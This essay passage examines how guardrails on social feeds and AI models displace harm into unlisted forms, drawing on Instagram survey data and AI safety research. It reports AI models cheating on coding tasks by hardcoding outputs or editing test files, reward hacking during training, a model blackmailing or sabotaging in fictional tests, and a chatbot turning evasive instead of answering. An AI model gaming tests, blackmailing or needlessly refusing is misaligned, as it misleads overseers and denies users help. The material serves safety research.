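The 22 issues included seeing too many advertisements, the app crashing and too few people seeing one's posts, so the 51% isn't a measure of serious harm. It would also have been higher if everyone had answered all 22 questions instead of five.

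In his email, Bejar put the share of 13–15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances that week at 24.4%, but the researchers later lowered it to 13%. Bejar explains that the original percentages covered only people who had reported at least one bad experience. In the slides, that group is 54.1% of 13–15-year-olds, and 54.1% of 24.4% is 13.2%, which matches the correction. The same mistake could hide displacement or make it appear where there is none. If a guardrail reduces the number of people with any bad experience, the share of that smaller group reporting each remaining harm will rise, even if no harm has become more common.

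A survey with questions about 22 named issues can still miss others, so an open question, such as "Did anything here make you feel worse this week, and what was it?", should come first. Bejar's former team at Facebook built a reporting tool that prompted teenagers to describe what was happening, what emotion they felt and how strong it was, and tested the wording with teenagers. An early version covered only bullying and harassment, and 11% of 13–14-year-olds who started it finished. A later version had more steps and covered more kinds of problem, and 82% finished.

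Free-text complaints can also reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. If a type of complaint makes up 1% of all complaints, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^300). Complaints are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because so few people complain. After finding a new harm this way, staff can add a question about it to the next survey and look for it in the saved sample.

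Surveys should ask how bad an experience was as well as whether it happened. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Instagram's recent changes made reported bullying less severe but no less common. A substitute harm could affect as many people as the original harm, but more severely.

### Looking at what people saw

In Meta's study of teenagers and body image, researchers labelled by hand both posts about bodies and dieting and other provocative posts. Reuters reports that Meta classified the other posts under headings such as "Risky behavior" and "Suffering". Together, the two groups of posts made up 27% of what teenagers with frequent negative feelings saw, compared with 13.6% for other teenagers.

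Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. If the tools missed the same share for both groups, a dashboard based on them would have shown about 0.4% for the first group and 0.2% for the second, instead of 27% and 13.6%. The researchers weren't surprised, because Meta had only recently begun to build a detector for this material.

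The study didn't test for displacement, but a later change would make such a test possible. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had halved the age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram since July 2025. Meta could label a new sample by the same method and check whether permitted posts about bodies had replaced the restricted content.

Each time a filter removes a post from a feed, the feed's owner can record which post takes its place. A chatbot's developer can send the same prompts to versions trained with and without the guardrail. In either case, labellers need to know something about the user, because a diet video may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. They also need a general question about whether the item could harm that user, because they will miss unlisted harms if they have only a checklist of known ones.

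### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a survey records whether each user had a particular bad experience in the past week. A common approximation for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. A sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up: 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

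| Rise in the harm | p | d | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 5.5% among all users | 5.25% | 0.5 points | 32,000 |
| From 5% to 10% in 2% of users, measured among all users | 5.05% | 0.1 points | 770,000 |
| From 5% to 10% in 2% of users, measured only among them | 7.5% | 5 points | 440 |

The formula is for groups of equal size. If the holdout is much smaller than the rest of the population and everyone outside it answers the same survey, the holdout needs only about half as many people as the formula gives, or 16,000 for the first row.

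The second and third rows describe the same harm. A doubling among 2% of users changes the average by only a tenth of a point, so an ordinary experiment would miss it. This matters for chatbots because training in simulation produced harm aimed at a group of just this size. Sampling only those users makes the harm easy to detect, as long as the company can identify them. If it can identify them only by asking, it will need to screen about 22,000 people per experimental group to find 440 who qualify, still far fewer than the 770,000 needed without screening.

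The company should choose its subgroups before the launch and define them by information from that time, such as earlier survey answers or viewing habits. If it groups people by what they watch afterwards, the guardrail may change who belongs to each group. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at several platforms frequently saw large differences in effects by country, age or amount of use, while staff at others thought most changes had similar proportional effects on most groups. YouTube has worked on reducing "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than average viewing of it across all users.

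The formula also assumes that observations are independent. By this formula, distinguishing a 10.5% share of harmful posts from a 3.3% share takes about 200 posts per group, but 200 posts from four teenagers would mostly reflect those four. Labellers should take a few posts from each of many people.

Changes in broad outcomes are even harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes can alter how many people report a specific experience, but typically move well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. For effects measured in standard deviations, the formula becomes n ≈ 16/d², so detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 160,000. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but measures of general well-being showed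 no effect. Finding no change in well-being is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail has caused no new harm. Questions about specific experiences are more sensitive, which is another reason to use people's answers to open questions to write specific questions.

Asking many questions creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a guardrail has no effect and the company tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance is usually lower in practice because real metrics often move together. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of metrics, which gives 0.25% for each. This nearly doubles the sample needed, from 32,000 to about 60,000 per group in the first row of the table. Instagram applied this correction to its 2021 survey, and the results didn't change.

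Another remedy is to treat the first result as provisional and repeat the test on new users. With 20 metrics and no real effect, the chance that any metric gives a false alarm in both tests is about 5%. But a real harm with an 80% chance of detection in each test has only a 64% chance of being detected in both. A company that would rather investigate a few false alarms than miss a serious harm should follow up the first result even if the second is inconclusive.

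### Adding up the harms

A guardrail can be worth having even if it causes some displacement. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gives the figures needed to judge this for AI models that write code. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. A model could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its program or by editing the test files. The main guardrail combined a written policy against cheating with a tool for reporting faulty tests. Each model attempted each problem five times with the guardrail and five times without it, for a total of 360 runs in each condition.

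Cheating fell from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%, while solutions that a judge model labelled "heuristic" rose from 6.9% to 9.4%. The label covered shortcuts that the judge couldn't confirm as correct and general, but that showed no sign of being written to fit the tests. Some runs with heuristic solutions also involved editing a test file, so adding the two percentages would count those runs twice.

| Number of runs | Without the guardrail | With it | Change |
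|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 85 | 19 | −66 |
| Heuristic solution | 25 | 34 | +9 |
| Both | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Either | 102 (28.3%) | 50 (13.9%) | −52 |

Combined misbehaviour fell by half, or 52 runs. Cheating alone fell by 66 runs, but runs with a heuristic solution and no cheating rose from 17 to 31. This increase, which may be a substitute for cheating, offset about a fifth of the drop in cheating.

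That rise could be due to chance. By the formula, reliably detecting a change of that size takes about 660 runs per group. The runs also weren't independent, because the same nine problems appeared 40 times each. Gomez estimates that when a comparison accounts for this repetition, 360 runs are worth only about 27 independent ones.

The total also counts every incident equally. If a heuristic solution does w times as much harm as cheating, the guardrail reduces total harm as long as 14w is less than 66, or w is below about 4.7. An unverified shortcut is unlikely to be nearly five times as bad as a falsified test, so the guardrail almost certainly helped. Weights for a feed would be harder to agree on. The company should set them before seeing the results, or report the value of w at which its conclusion would change.

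An overall average can hide a guardrail's failure in one model. In the same study, Gomez tested a weaker guardrail by replacing the policy and the tool with a brief instruction not to cheat. Cheating fell to 16.9% overall, but Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 22 of its 45 runs, up from 11. The whole increase came from runs in which it edited test files, and its submitted solution was correct in all of those runs. The instruction defined cheating as passing the tests without a correct, general solution, so it arguably allowed a model with a correct solution to alter a faulty test. This looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, although an increase in one of eight models could be chance.

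Net harm should also include what the guardrail does to people who did nothing wrong. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, overturned the removal of Instagram posts that raised awareness of eating disorders. In one post, a user described their eating disorder, said they hoped to educate others, and thanked people for their support. Removing such a post may lower the count of posts about eating disorders while taking support away from people who need it. Instagram's 2021 survey could detect some of this harm because it included a question about whether Instagram had wrongly removed a post.

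### What outsiders can check

People outside a platform can test whether a block works. Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz describes a review of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, in which Bejar took part, and Reuters' own checks. Instagram had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", a phrase that accounts promoting eating disorders had long used as a hashtag. A test account registered to a teenager could still find the material by typing the words without a space. Such a test takes minutes and needs no help from the company, but it doesn't detect a shift to an unlisted harm because it only checks whether a listed harm is blocked.

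Researchers can also use test accounts to look for permitted content. For Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, researchers set up five of Instagram's restricted Teen Accounts in 2025, followed mainstream accounts about health, fitness and dieting, and recorded the recommendations for two weeks. All five accounts received sensitive content, and four received posts about body image or disordered eating. Even if the five were a random sample of accounts with those interests, the result would only show that probably more than 55% of such accounts receive sensitive content, because a lower share would produce five out of five less than 5% of the time. The audit also had no comparison from before Teen Accounts existed, so it can't show whether the restrictions made such posts more or less common.

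Outside groups could run the same set of test accounts every month and save everything the accounts receive, so that they already have a baseline when a platform announces a new guardrail. Test accounts don't behave like real teenagers, though, and can't report how a post made them feel. Volunteers who install browser extensions can describe their reactions, but desktop extensions miss what people see in mobile apps.

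Only the platform can supply results from its own holdout. Bejar argues that companies could let outside experts examine their data without breaching users' privacy, and told the Senate that his team at Facebook had done so regularly. Meta has since reduced outside access by closing CrowdTangle. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act allows vetted researchers to request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. To study displacement, it would be most useful to request survey answers from users inside and outside a holdout, and samples of the posts that replaced blocked ones.

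Bejar also wants regulators to make companies publish survey results regularly, including the percentage of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances each quarter. "The company was grading its own homework," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*. Publishing the results would put pressure on companies to reduce the harms the survey covers. By Bejar's account, Meta's staff have incentives to improve any metric the company adopts, so a fixed set of published questions would become another list of specific harms. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring an open question in every survey and having an outside body choose some new questions each time.

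## Revising guardrails while the system keeps learning

A list of guardrails is always somewhat out of date, because someone has to notice a harm before adding a guardrail against it. How much this matters depends on how far the optimiser moves between updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 shows that a fixed objective drives anything it omits to the lowest possible value. They also prove that designers can avoid this by revising the objective often enough.

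### What regular updates can guarantee

In the interactive version of the model, the designers inspect the state of the world at regular intervals. Each time, they can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off, which freezes the state. This control alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the optimiser does enormous damage to an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the first inspection. The only safe choice then is never to start it.

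Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning it never chooses a state if another possible state would score at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more.

Their Theorem 3 covers which attributes to include in the proxy. The designers rank all attributes by sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resource) and include the J highest, scoring them as true utility would with everything else at its current value. Close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility, because resources move from less valuable uses to more valuable ones. The guarantee is only local because sensitivities change as resources move.

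In the four-attribute feed, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the chronological start, revenue and engagement quality are at 1, with sensitivities of 0.5, while diversity and well-being are at 7, with sensitivities of 0.07, so the designers are right to leave well-being out of the proxy at first. The omission becomes a mistake once revenue and engagement quality rise above 5 and diversity and well-being fall below it, because utility is then more sensitive to the second pair. If the designers next check when revenue and engagement quality have reached 5.5, utility is 19.9 out of a possible 20, and they can change the proxy with almost no loss. If they never check, utility ends at 14.1.

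Proposition 4 turns this into a limit on the optimiser's speed. If the optimiser moves at most ε per unit of time and the designers review it every δ units, it can travel at most εδ between reviews. Improvement is certain as long as moving that far keeps the optimiser within the region where Theorem 3 holds. Halving the optimiser's speed therefore helps as much as reviewing it twice as often.

The process can still stall. Suppose three attributes are at 3 and the fourth is at 8.54, for a utility of 17.5. Those three tie for the highest sensitivity, so a proxy that can include only two attributes must omit one that matters just as much, and the theorem no longer applies.

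### Holding everything else fixed

Another of their results, which doesn't depend on speed, is that if the optimiser can't change any unmentioned attribute, every gain on a proxy scored in this way is an equal gain in utility. But there may be little left to gain. In the chronological feed, holding diversity and well-being at 7 takes 98 of the 100 units of resource, so revenue and engagement quality stay at 1 and utility stays at 16.

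Combining the two approaches works better. At each review, the designers name the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually reaches the best possible state. The stalled feed gets there in three rounds. In the first, trading off the attribute at 8.54 against one of those at 3 brings both to 6.40 and raises utility to 18.8. In the second, trading off an attribute at 6.40 against another at 3 brings both to 5 and raises utility to 19.4. The third round does the same with the remaining pair, so all the attributes end at 5.

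### Which assumptions fail on a platform

To choose the right attributes, designers must know how much each one currently matters, including those outside the proxy. They can't know this for an attribute they don't monitor. The theorem is more useful for attributes they can measure occasionally but can't score for every post, such as well-being reported in surveys.

Real optimisers also cause a lot of harm for little or no gain. A company may launch the first design that passes its test, without looking for another that would earn the same revenue with less harm. A spam network may fill thousands of feeds with junk to get a few clicks.

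Speed is a harder problem because producers can change their posts within days, while the full effects of a ranking change can take more than a month to appear, as they did in Facebook's holdout. Weekly reviews of the feed don't help if the damage takes a year to measure, so the company would have to slow the rollout instead.

A platform keeps changing even after its optimiser is switched off. Producers keep posting, and the feed usually becomes chronological, which can raise the share of untrustworthy posts.

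### Writing penalties during training

Frequent revision is easier while a chatbot is still in training, because developers can discourage a harmful pattern before any user meets it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a method called Dynalize, in which one language model writes penalties while another is learning. The training reward is

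reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The procedure runs as follows:

1. At each training step, the chatbot writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. Every five steps, a large model called the proposer reads two responses to each of 16 prompts, with their scores and the current penalties. It looks for bad habits in responses that scored above the average for their prompt.
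3. The proposer describes a habit as a rule that a judge can check on a single response. It needs examples from at least two prompts, and a second check rejects rules that duplicate existing ones. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller model checks every response against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it.

Training reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt. If 4 of 16 responses trigger a penalty of 0.5, the average falls by 0.125, so those four lose 0.375 relative to the average and the other twelve gain 0.125. If all 16 trigger the penalty, the average falls by as much as each score, and the penalty has no effect. The proposer therefore has to identify a habit before it appears in every response.

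Baldo and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, with and without Dynalize. The first task was replying to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The second was writing short stories, using a reward model based on readers' preferences. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing.

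| Task and training | Best quality | Average quality, steps 150–200 | Quality at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

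Simply stopping the ordinary runs at their best point would have closed about two-thirds of Dynalize's late lead in counselling and three-fifths of its late lead in writing. About half of the late counselling gain came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, natural and unformulaic language, which is close to what the penalties target. Scores on the other four criteria improved too.

The proposer was also the benchmark's judge, but two other models rated the same counselling conversations, and their ratings showed gains at least as large. No patients took part, and the counselling comparison used one run of each kind.

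### Whether the list is ever finished

Five of the 20 penalties accepted in the counselling run, at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concerned unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. The penalty at step 25 covered scientific explanations attached to a simple activity, and the one at step 102 covered short lectures about why a symptom matters. The model may have moved to the nearest unblocked strategy after each penalty. Alternatively, the earlier penalties may have reduced a single habit without eliminating it, and the duplicate check may have missed the overlap. Telling these apart would take the same before-and-after comparison as any other claim of displacement.

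The counselling list gained 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100, so it showed little sign of being complete. The creative writing list gained 11 and then 4 over the same periods. One writing penalty, against excessive length, was added at step 25, later dropped, and had to be restored at step 45. Keeping old penalties as occasional tests would catch such relapses.

Baldo and colleagues tried fixing the reward model instead of adding penalties. They added about 15,000 new pairs of responses to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the model. Each new pair matched a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one penalty. When they trained the chatbot on the new reward model alone, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing.

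They describe most of the habits that Dynalize found with the new reward model as different, but several look familiar, including stacked questions and over-explaining. One new habit was closing a conversation with a fragment such as "Night," the opposite of the old padding. The retraining may have overcorrected, since so many of the original penalties were for wordy replies.

Repeated retraining can do more to limit over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new preferences on the latest chatbot's responses in each of four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The damage from over-optimising shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some damage remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the data from every round worked much better than using only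 part of it, which is another reason to keep old guardrails.

Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize can penalise a pattern only after it appears in the chatbot's responses. Rare patterns may take a long time to find. Suppose a harm affects only the 2% of users who are gameable, as in the simulated therapy conversations. The chance that at least two of the proposer's 16 prompts come from such users is about 4%. Even if the proposer recognised the harm every time this happened, it would need 25 reviews on average, which would take 125 of the 200 training steps. Rules that a judge must check against a single reply are also poorly suited to gradual harms such as emotional reliance.

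### Optimising less

Designers can also limit how hard the system optimises, which requires no list of harms. Cross and colleagues show why this matters with an example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. The AI scores three of the four possible settings exactly as people do, but scores the fourth highest, even though it makes two trains crash. If the AI maximises its score, it will choose the crash, the worst outcome, because of one wrong score.

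The simplest limit is to stop optimizing early. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study systems that write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be an answer whose score overstates its quality, much as the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated an item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, designers can search for the peak, but they need ratings of true quality to find it. If those ratings leave out a harm, the stopping point may come too late to prevent it.

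Another limit penalises the chatbot for moving away from a trusted starting model. For each answer, training subtracts

β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

An answer that has become 10 times as likely loses 2.3β, and one that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 6.9β. The penalty discourages unfamiliar answers, including improvements and answers whose faults nobody has named. Because it grows slowly, a large enough reward can outweigh it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that results move further from the ideal as errors in the reward grow and as this penalty gets weaker.

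### Choosing at random from the best options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a firmer limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Designers start with a trusted source of options, such as actions a person might take, and rank them by the proxy. The system then picks at random from the top fraction, q. It can't choose any option more than 1/q times as often as the trusted source would, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's.

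Suppose a trusted model writes 1,000 equally likely answers, with proxy scores spaced evenly from 0.1 to 100. Each score equals the answer's true value, except that the top-scoring answer is dangerous and has a true value of −1,000.

| How the system chooses | Average proxy score | Chance of the dangerous answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all answers | 50.1 | 0.1% | 49.0 |
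| At random from the top 10% | 95.1 | 1% | 84.1 |
| At random from the top 1% | 99.6 | 10% | −10.5 |
| Always the top answer | 100 | 100% | −1,000 |

Choosing from the top 10% of answers gives up about five points of proxy score compared with always taking the top answer. If no answer were dangerous, this would lower real quality by five points. In this case, choosing from the top 10% avoids a disaster 99% of the time. The right fraction depends on how common and how damaging the bad answers are, which designers may not know.

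Quantilisation protects poorly against common harms. If 5% of the trusted model's answers are flattering and all of them score in the top 10%, they make up half of that group. The method is better suited to rare disasters than to flattery or borderline posts, which may be common in any realistic starting set. Even a harm with a 1% chance per answer produces about 10,000 dangerous answers in every million. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

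Experiments only partly support the idea. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilisers on three tasks with full optimisers and with systems that simply imitated people. In a pinball game, the full optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. The quantilisers beat the full optimisers in all three tasks but did somewhat worse than imitation in two. In a simple grid game in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a quantiliser earned much more true reward than an ordinary learner, though its results varied more.

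Choosing too loosely also wastes useful information. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related method on models that control robots. The method favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top one. Good settings gave results 8–9 points better than no selection, but a very loose setting lost most of that gain.

### Working rules

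Proposition 4 suggests how to set a review schedule even where its assumptions don't hold exactly:

time between reviews + time to measure + time to act ≤ tolerable change ÷ fastest likely rate of change

Suppose harmful but permitted posts make up 3% of views, and the company would treat 6% as an emergency. If past launches raised similar shares by at most half a percentage point a week, the company has six weeks to detect and reverse a rise. If labelling a sample takes two weeks and reversing a change takes one, it should take a sample at least every three weeks. If measurement alone takes longer than six weeks, sampling more often won't help, and the company should release the change to fewer users or more gradually. Reviews should be most frequent just after a new guardrail is introduced, when producers are still finding out what it doesn't block.

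Chatbot developers should test every saved version on a measure that training doesn't reward, and stop training when that measure falls while the reward rises. They should decide in advance how large a fall should make them stop, because scores vary by chance.

The person who can halt the system shouldn't have targets that depend on the launch, and should be able to act on a tester's unease before anyone has named the harm. OpenAI failed to act on such unease in April 2025. A halt also needs a fallback that staff have already tried. A chatbot can return to its previous version. For a feed, the last ranking that passed review is safer than an untested switch to chronological order.

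Staff should record how each blocked tactic earned its reward. A team could reasonably change the objective at the third patch against tactics that earn reward in the same way. The number is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance prevents the team from always trying one more patch. Under this rule, the counselling run would have stopped at step 102, with the third penalty on unrequested explanations. The team should also change the objective if it keeps adding new patches or if total harm doesn't fall.

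The change has to alter what earns the reward. In the simulated booking task, showing users the error would do this. Retraining on examples of past failures may not be enough, since the first penalty Dynalize added with the retrained counselling model was again for over-explaining.

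## Choosing between a list of prohibitions and a broad objective

A team that gives up on patching its list of prohibitions can replace it with a broad objective, which represents the user's overall interest instead of naming separate harms. It can also permit only what somebody has approved. Most companies combine these approaches, so they have to decide which to use for each harm.

### What a list does well

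Suppose one company tells its chatbot never to claim that a failed booking succeeded, and another tells its chatbot to act in the user's interest. Anyone with the booking records can check whether the first chatbot complied, but two people judging the second may disagree about whether it helped someone by talking them out of an expensive trip. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a study of how well models describe their own rules, rests on a similar expectation that precise rules should lead different judges to similar verdicts, while vague ones may not.

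With precise rules, producers and users also know in advance what will happen, and regulators and courts have something to enforce. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, adds that rules make a model harder to manipulate. A rule without exceptions leaves users less to argue about, whereas if a chatbot may do whatever is best on balance, a user only has to persuade it that a harmful answer is best.

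A rule is hard to reinterpret, but training can weaken this protection by rewarding the reinterpretation. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a 20-billion-parameter model five written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for breaking that rule on some requests, and it learned to do so. The model's written reasoning before 92% of its harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for a model that received the same rewards but hadn't been taught the rules.

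Precisely worded rules can still be evaded. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game. It used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones in the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow these exchanges. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

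### What a broad objective adds

A broad objective can cover harms that nobody has named. For example, an instruction to serve the user's lasting interests applies to both flattery and endorsing a user's anger. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution favouring judgement over rules is, in principle, more robust when circumstances change.

Which approach stops more harm depends on how much of the harm is on the list. Suppose a list stops 95% of listed harm and none of the rest, while a judge model applying a broad objective stops 60% of all harm. The broad objective stops more if listed harms make up less than 63% of the total (0.6 ÷ 0.95). Bejar says well over 90% of the problems reported at Facebook broke no rule. If harm divides the same way, the list stops less than a tenth of it. Using both would stop 98% of listed harm and 60% of the rest, if the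 list and the judge make unrelated mistakes. The listed share also shrinks as an optimiser moves away from blocked tactics, so the list becomes less useful over time.

The 60% is the weak point, because somebody has to decide what serves a user's interest. A company that earns money from frequent use can decide that whatever brings people back is good for them. If the company leaves the decision to a model, the model will rely on its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that this may favour the perspectives best represented in that data, in ways that are hard to see before deployment.

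When a system optimises a score for a broad objective, that score is also only a proxy, as the platforms found when they changed their ranking objectives.

### Permitting only what has been approved

Yudkowsky recommends that an AI choose among strategies people have actively approved, instead of any conceivable strategy not on a list of prohibitions. A new tactic is then forbidden until someone reviews it. A music app for children might play only songs that its staff have heard, and a chatbot might answer questions about overdoses only with text that doctors have written.

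Permitting only approved behavior removes the nearest unblocked strategy, but it also blocks much that is useful. In the three-tactic example, permitting only z, the harmless tactic, reduces harm to zero but cuts the highest possible engagement to 1, less than half the maximum after a ban on x. Users lose too, because excluding all unreviewed posts when 1 in 100 is harmful removes 99 harmless posts for each harmful one. This is worthwhile only if one harmful post does more damage than 99 harmless ones do good.

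Approval can also fail if staff approve categories instead of individual items, because a producer can get diet advice into an approved category by filming it as a cookery video. Even individually approved items can do harm in combination. A recipe that is harmless by itself may harm a teenager with an eating disorder if their feed shows nothing but recipes. Approved-only systems therefore still need limits on how often they show each item and to whom.

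### Whether a model can learn the rule behind the list

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether a system could infer a general rule from specific prohibitions. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red ones, then black ones with enamel. Armstrong proposed that the robot should use these prohibitions as evidence to infer what general behaviour they are meant to prevent. Ideally, it would learn enough from varied prohibitions to infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children.

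A calculation shows when such an inference is sound. Suppose the robot first considers two explanations equally likely. Either its owner objects to breaking any vase, or the owner objects to each colour with a separate 50% chance. If the robot breaks vases of five colours and the owner objects every time, that result was certain under the first explanation but had only a 1 in 32 chance under the second, so the first is now 32 times as likely as the second. But if the robot also breaks a green vase and the owner sees it and doesn't object, the general rule must be wrong.

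Platforms constantly supply evidence that unlisted harms are allowed. A model that learned from Instagram's rules, for example, could learn that posts judging people's bodies are acceptable. To teach a model to avoid harm in general, designers would have to label permitted harms as harms, which requires them to notice those harms first.

Neural networks may learn a broad rule from specific prohibitions because they often learn simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of the vase colours that must not be broken. This tendency works against designers when the unwanted rule is simpler. For a chatbot, "say what earns a thumbs-up" is simpler than "say what is good for this person", and fits the training data at least as well.

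Critics of the vase example object that real designers would forbid breaking merchandise rather than write a patch for each colour. Similarly, a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. This objection is reasonable for vases, where everyone knows the right category, but less convincing for a chatbot, where flattery, endorsing anger and encouraging dependence may not look like one category until all three have appeared. Yudkowsky doubts that any set of examples written by people would cover everything they value. Armstrong also left open whether the system might learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

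None of this applies to a fixed ranking formula, where any generalisation has to come from the classifiers that feed it.

### Specific and general principles in training

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early test from Anthropic, compared a list with a broad objective. In Constitutional AI, a language model reads two answers and picks the better one according to a written principle. Its choices train a second model to score answers, and those scores can then serve as the reward for training a chatbot. The list targeted five traits, such as stated desires for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each. The broad objective was written as nine wordings of the question of which answer was best for humanity.

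The researchers tested both scoring models on nine sets of questions about such traits. At 175 billion parameters, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits and reasonably well on most. The main exception was an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the general model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity. The general principles seemed to work only at the largest size, but that threshold is probably out of date.

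The model trained on a specific list of five traits also recognised traits outside that list, such as narcissism, with acceptable accuracy. But the general model was better at judging ordinary harmful answers, and even outperformed a model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

When Kundu and colleagues used the general score as a chatbot's only reward, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps and sent people to experts instead of answering. An automatic measure of harmful content rated it the most harmless of the three chatbots compared, but crowdworkers, who were told to mark down evasive answers, disagreed. Adding human ratings of helpfulness to the reward prevented the evasion. In this small example, a broad objective became a proxy, and the automatic measure did not detect the resulting evasiveness.

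All nine tests measured what models said rather than what they did, and all concerned traits that the researchers had already named. The tests therefore can't show how well a general principle covers harms that nobody has thought of. Kundu and colleagues caution that a model trained this way can look robustly harmless and still fail unpredictably. They conclude that both kinds of principle are useful, since specific ones give finer control over particular harms.

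Later work at Anthropic found that models learn less from examples of good behaviour than from explanations of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

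In another set of training examples, less like the test, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice in line with the company's constitution. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour as much as training on the best set of near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a wider test of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A model trained on variations of a company's tests may therefore pass them and still misbehave in other situations.

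Khursheed and colleagues found less benefit from giving reasons. They wrote three versions of the same five rules: one without reasons, one that told the model to follow the rules because they were its rules, and one that derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Once training rewarded breaking the rules, the choice of version made little difference. But they tested only one small model, and national loyalty is an odd reason not to cause harm. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them.

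These results are compatible if giving a model reasons for a rule helps it apply the rule in new situations but doesn't keep it from breaking the rule when training rewards that. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the later training didn't deliberately reward the opposite behaviour. A chatbot trained on user approval is closer to the models that Khursheed and colleagues studied, because some users reward what the rules forbid.

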